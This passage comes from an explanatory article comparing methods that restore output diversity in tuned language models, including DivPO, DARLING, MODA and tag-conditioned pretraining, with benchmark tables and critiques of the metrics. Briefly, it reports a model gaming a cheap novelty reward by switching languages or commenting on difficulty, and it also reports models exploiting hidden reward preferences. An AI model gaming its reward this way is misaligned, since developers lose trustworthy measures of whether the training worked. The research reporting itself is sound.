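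So prompting recovers part of the diversity lost in stories, which may be enough for many users. Some of the base model's extra variety comes from poor or off-topic stories that aren't worth recovering. How much prompting can recover depends on what the model can still produce after tuning. The models already use thieves and glaciers as metaphors for time, so a different prompt can make these metaphors more common. Prompting seems less likely to help with a maths problem that a model fails in all 128 attempts after RLVR, and none of these prompting experiments tried to recover such lost solutions.

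Prompting also works only if someone thinks to ask for diverse responses. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can ask on the user's behalf by changing the system prompt or rewriting requests inside the product.

### Training on rare good answers

Developers who do retrain have several options. Preference matching and MARA change the objective or the reward, inverse probability scaling raises the reward for rare outcomes, and stance-distribution matching sets the mix of views in advance. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, leaves the DPO training rule as it is and changes only the pairs that go into it. For each prompt:

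1. The model writes a pool of responses.
2. A reward model scores each one.
3. A threshold ρ, given as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores, defines two groups. Responses within ρ of the top score are good enough to prefer, and those within ρ of the bottom score are poor enough to reject.
4. The most unusual response in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common response in the poor group becomes the rejected one.
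5. Ordinary DPO trains the model on the pair.

Suppose the jokes in a pool score from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%. A scarecrow pun scoring 10 and a rarer joke about a beekeeper scoring 8 both belong to the good group. DivPO prefers the beekeeper joke because it is rarer, whereas ordinary DPO would prefer the pun for its higher score. Setting ρ to zero makes DivPO the same as ordinary DPO. To measure how unusual a response was, Lanchantin and colleagues tried the model's own probability for the response, the frequency of its words and judgments from another language model.

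They first tested the method on the invented people, asking 10,000 times for a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Diversity is the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes. Both trained models in the table generated new pairs throughout training.

| Model | Diversity | Correctly formatted outputs |
|---|---|---|
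| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama after DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Llama after DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's summary describes this as 45.6% more diversity than DPO, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's diversity was more than six times DPO's. The gain over the original Llama is also larger than it looks, because fewer than half of Llama's outputs counted and new names are easier to find in a smaller sample. A separate reward model scored DivPO's outputs as highly as the original Llama's.

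The loss of quality is clearer in a story task, where the models listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO at ρ = 30% used 74.6% more different words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. A larger ρ gave more variety and lower quality. For one title, "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists contained 31 different words after DPO and 58 after DivPO, with the same average score.

### Rewarding answers for being different

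*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING), which builds on GRPO and samples eight answers per prompt. A classifier groups answers that mean the same thing, and the method multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming play on the two meanings of "bug", and the other two are each unlike the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two-thirds of its score, while the other two jokes keep their full scores. If all four are equally funny, training favours the two unusual ones.

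The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column of figures shows the number of different answers among ten samples on NoveltyBench, and the second shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Different answers out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

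With the 70-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the number of different answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26 and again had a higher win rate than GRPO. DARLING also gave a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems on the first attempt and 61.0% within 128 attempts, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% after GRPO.

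The classifier in DARLING's reward learned from the same human labels as the one that scores NoveltyBench, so the benchmark partly measures what DARLING was trained to optimize. Much of the gain also depends on a second change, which was to stop dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With that division, the diversity reward produced only 3.35 different answers. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO, although the error ranges overlap.

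Li and colleagues also tried a reward that took less compute, which counted the four-token sequences in an answer that no other answer contained. It produced only 3.59 different answers, and in mathematics the model gamed it by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

MODA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), lets the user switch variety on and off. During training the model answers each prompt six times, with a system prompt that says only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. An answer earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if it passes a quality gate. The gate for each prompt comes from five answers by the original model:

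threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

where α sets how strict the gate is. Further penalties discourage long answers and changes of language. The roles have no descriptions, so any differences between them develop in training. Without a role, the model answers in its standard way.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it with and without written reasoning before the answer. They measured its accuracy on seven general benchmarks, using prompts that did not assign it a role.

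| Model | Embedding distance, Infinity-Chat | Answer quality, NoveltyBench | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning: original | 0.132 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| No reasoning: DARLING | 0.203 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| No reasoning: DivPO | 0.274 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| No reasoning: MODA | 0.482 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| Reasoning: original | 0.136 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| Reasoning: MODA | 0.909 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

Without reasoning, MODA did better on all three. The model named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one a hundred times, compared with about 18 before training. But when the task was to propose new research ideas based on earlier papers, the distance rose only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

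The result with reasoning looks less successful. Unrelated texts have an embedding distance of about 1, so an average of 0.909 between answers to the same question suggests that many answers strayed from the question. The quality score on NoveltyBench also dropped by almost a third. The gate evidently doesn't stop every poor answer, but it does matter. In a version that rewarded variety alone, accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

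### Keeping the choices a model learned in pretraining

DivPO, DARLING and MODA all work on a model that has already lost some variety. Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss during SFT, by separating the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. In their notation, z is a short list of tags such as a topic, a location or a character's name, and the goal is a model in which

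P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible tags. R, the chance of choosing certain tags, should stay as it was after pretraining. Q, the way the model writes a response once it has the tags, should change with tuning.

In one method for preserving diversity, a language model writes tags for every chunk of the pretraining text, and a new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. The SFT examples also have tags, but the training loss skips them, so SFT never directly teaches the model to prefer those tags. When a user sends a prompt, the model first generates tags and then writes a response that fits them. Asked for a story that begins "Once upon a time", one model generated tags for Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, then wrote a story based on them.

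The largest model had 2.5 billion parameters. On a measure of story diversity, the base model scored 8.56, the version with ordinary SFT scored 6.88, and the version with tags scored 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% with ordinary SFT.

The main drawback is that a developer has to plan for tagging before pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. A language model also has to tag all the pretraining text, which was 50 billion tokens for the largest model. The experiments stop after SFT, so it is unknown whether the variety would survive preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

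### Varied wording and repeated plots

A method can score well on diversity and still produce similar stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026 (a machine learning conference), found that emotional arcs and story openings converged even after training meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that the reward contains hidden preferences, which the model learns to exploit and training then amplifies.

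A diversity bonus based on characters and settings could still let a model's stories converge on the same kind of ending. If the reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher, a story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a taxi driver can both end hopefully and still receive the full bonus, because they count as different. Nothing then offsets the small advantage of hopeful endings.

Gains measured by wording or embeddings are therefore evidence only of more varied wording or embeddings. DivPO's story results are based on counts of different words. MODA trained on embedding distance, and all three of its diversity measures also use embeddings. One of MODA's own examples suggests that such measures can miss a pattern shared across answers. When the researchers asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MODA's six roles named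 six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night". Springer and colleagues' eight story attributes are more informative because they include narrative structure, but an average over all eight could hide a narrowing in one of them.

Embeddings track human judgement to some extent. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared several measures of diversity with human annotations. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.67 for vocabulary-based measures, 0.81 for embedding-based ones, and 0.93 for AI judges told which kind of variety mattered for the task. A fair test of a new method would measure diversity using features that its reward did not use, and preferably human readers.

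### Which tasks benefit from variety

The kind of variety worth preserving depends on the task. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses the date of Einstein's birthday as an example of a question that needs no variety. It has only one correct answer, so rewarding different answers can only add errors. In mathematics, the final answer should stay the same while the solution methods vary, and in fiction almost everything can vary. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* sorts tasks by the kind of variety that is useful, and its sampling method increases variety only where people want it.

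Karouzos and colleagues see a similar range in their results, from code, where much of the lost variety consisted of failed programs, to creative writing and contested values, where the loss risks imposing a single perspective. Some factual questions don't fit neatly into this range. On TruthfulQA, majority voting over 16 answers made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

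Variety among bad answers isn't useful, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts only responses that are good enough. By that measure, preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, are more diverse in meaning than base or SFT models because they write more good responses. For example, if a base model gives three usable answers out of ten, all different, and a tuned model gives nine that cover five ideas, the tuned model offers more choice even though it repeats itself.

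The right amount of diversity also depends on how many answers someone will check. On HumanEval, Olmo 3's Think model solved 87.7% of the programming problems on the first attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's extra samples repeating the same solutions. Think is therefore the better choice for a programmer who wants one answer, and Instruct for one with a test suite that can check 16 candidates.
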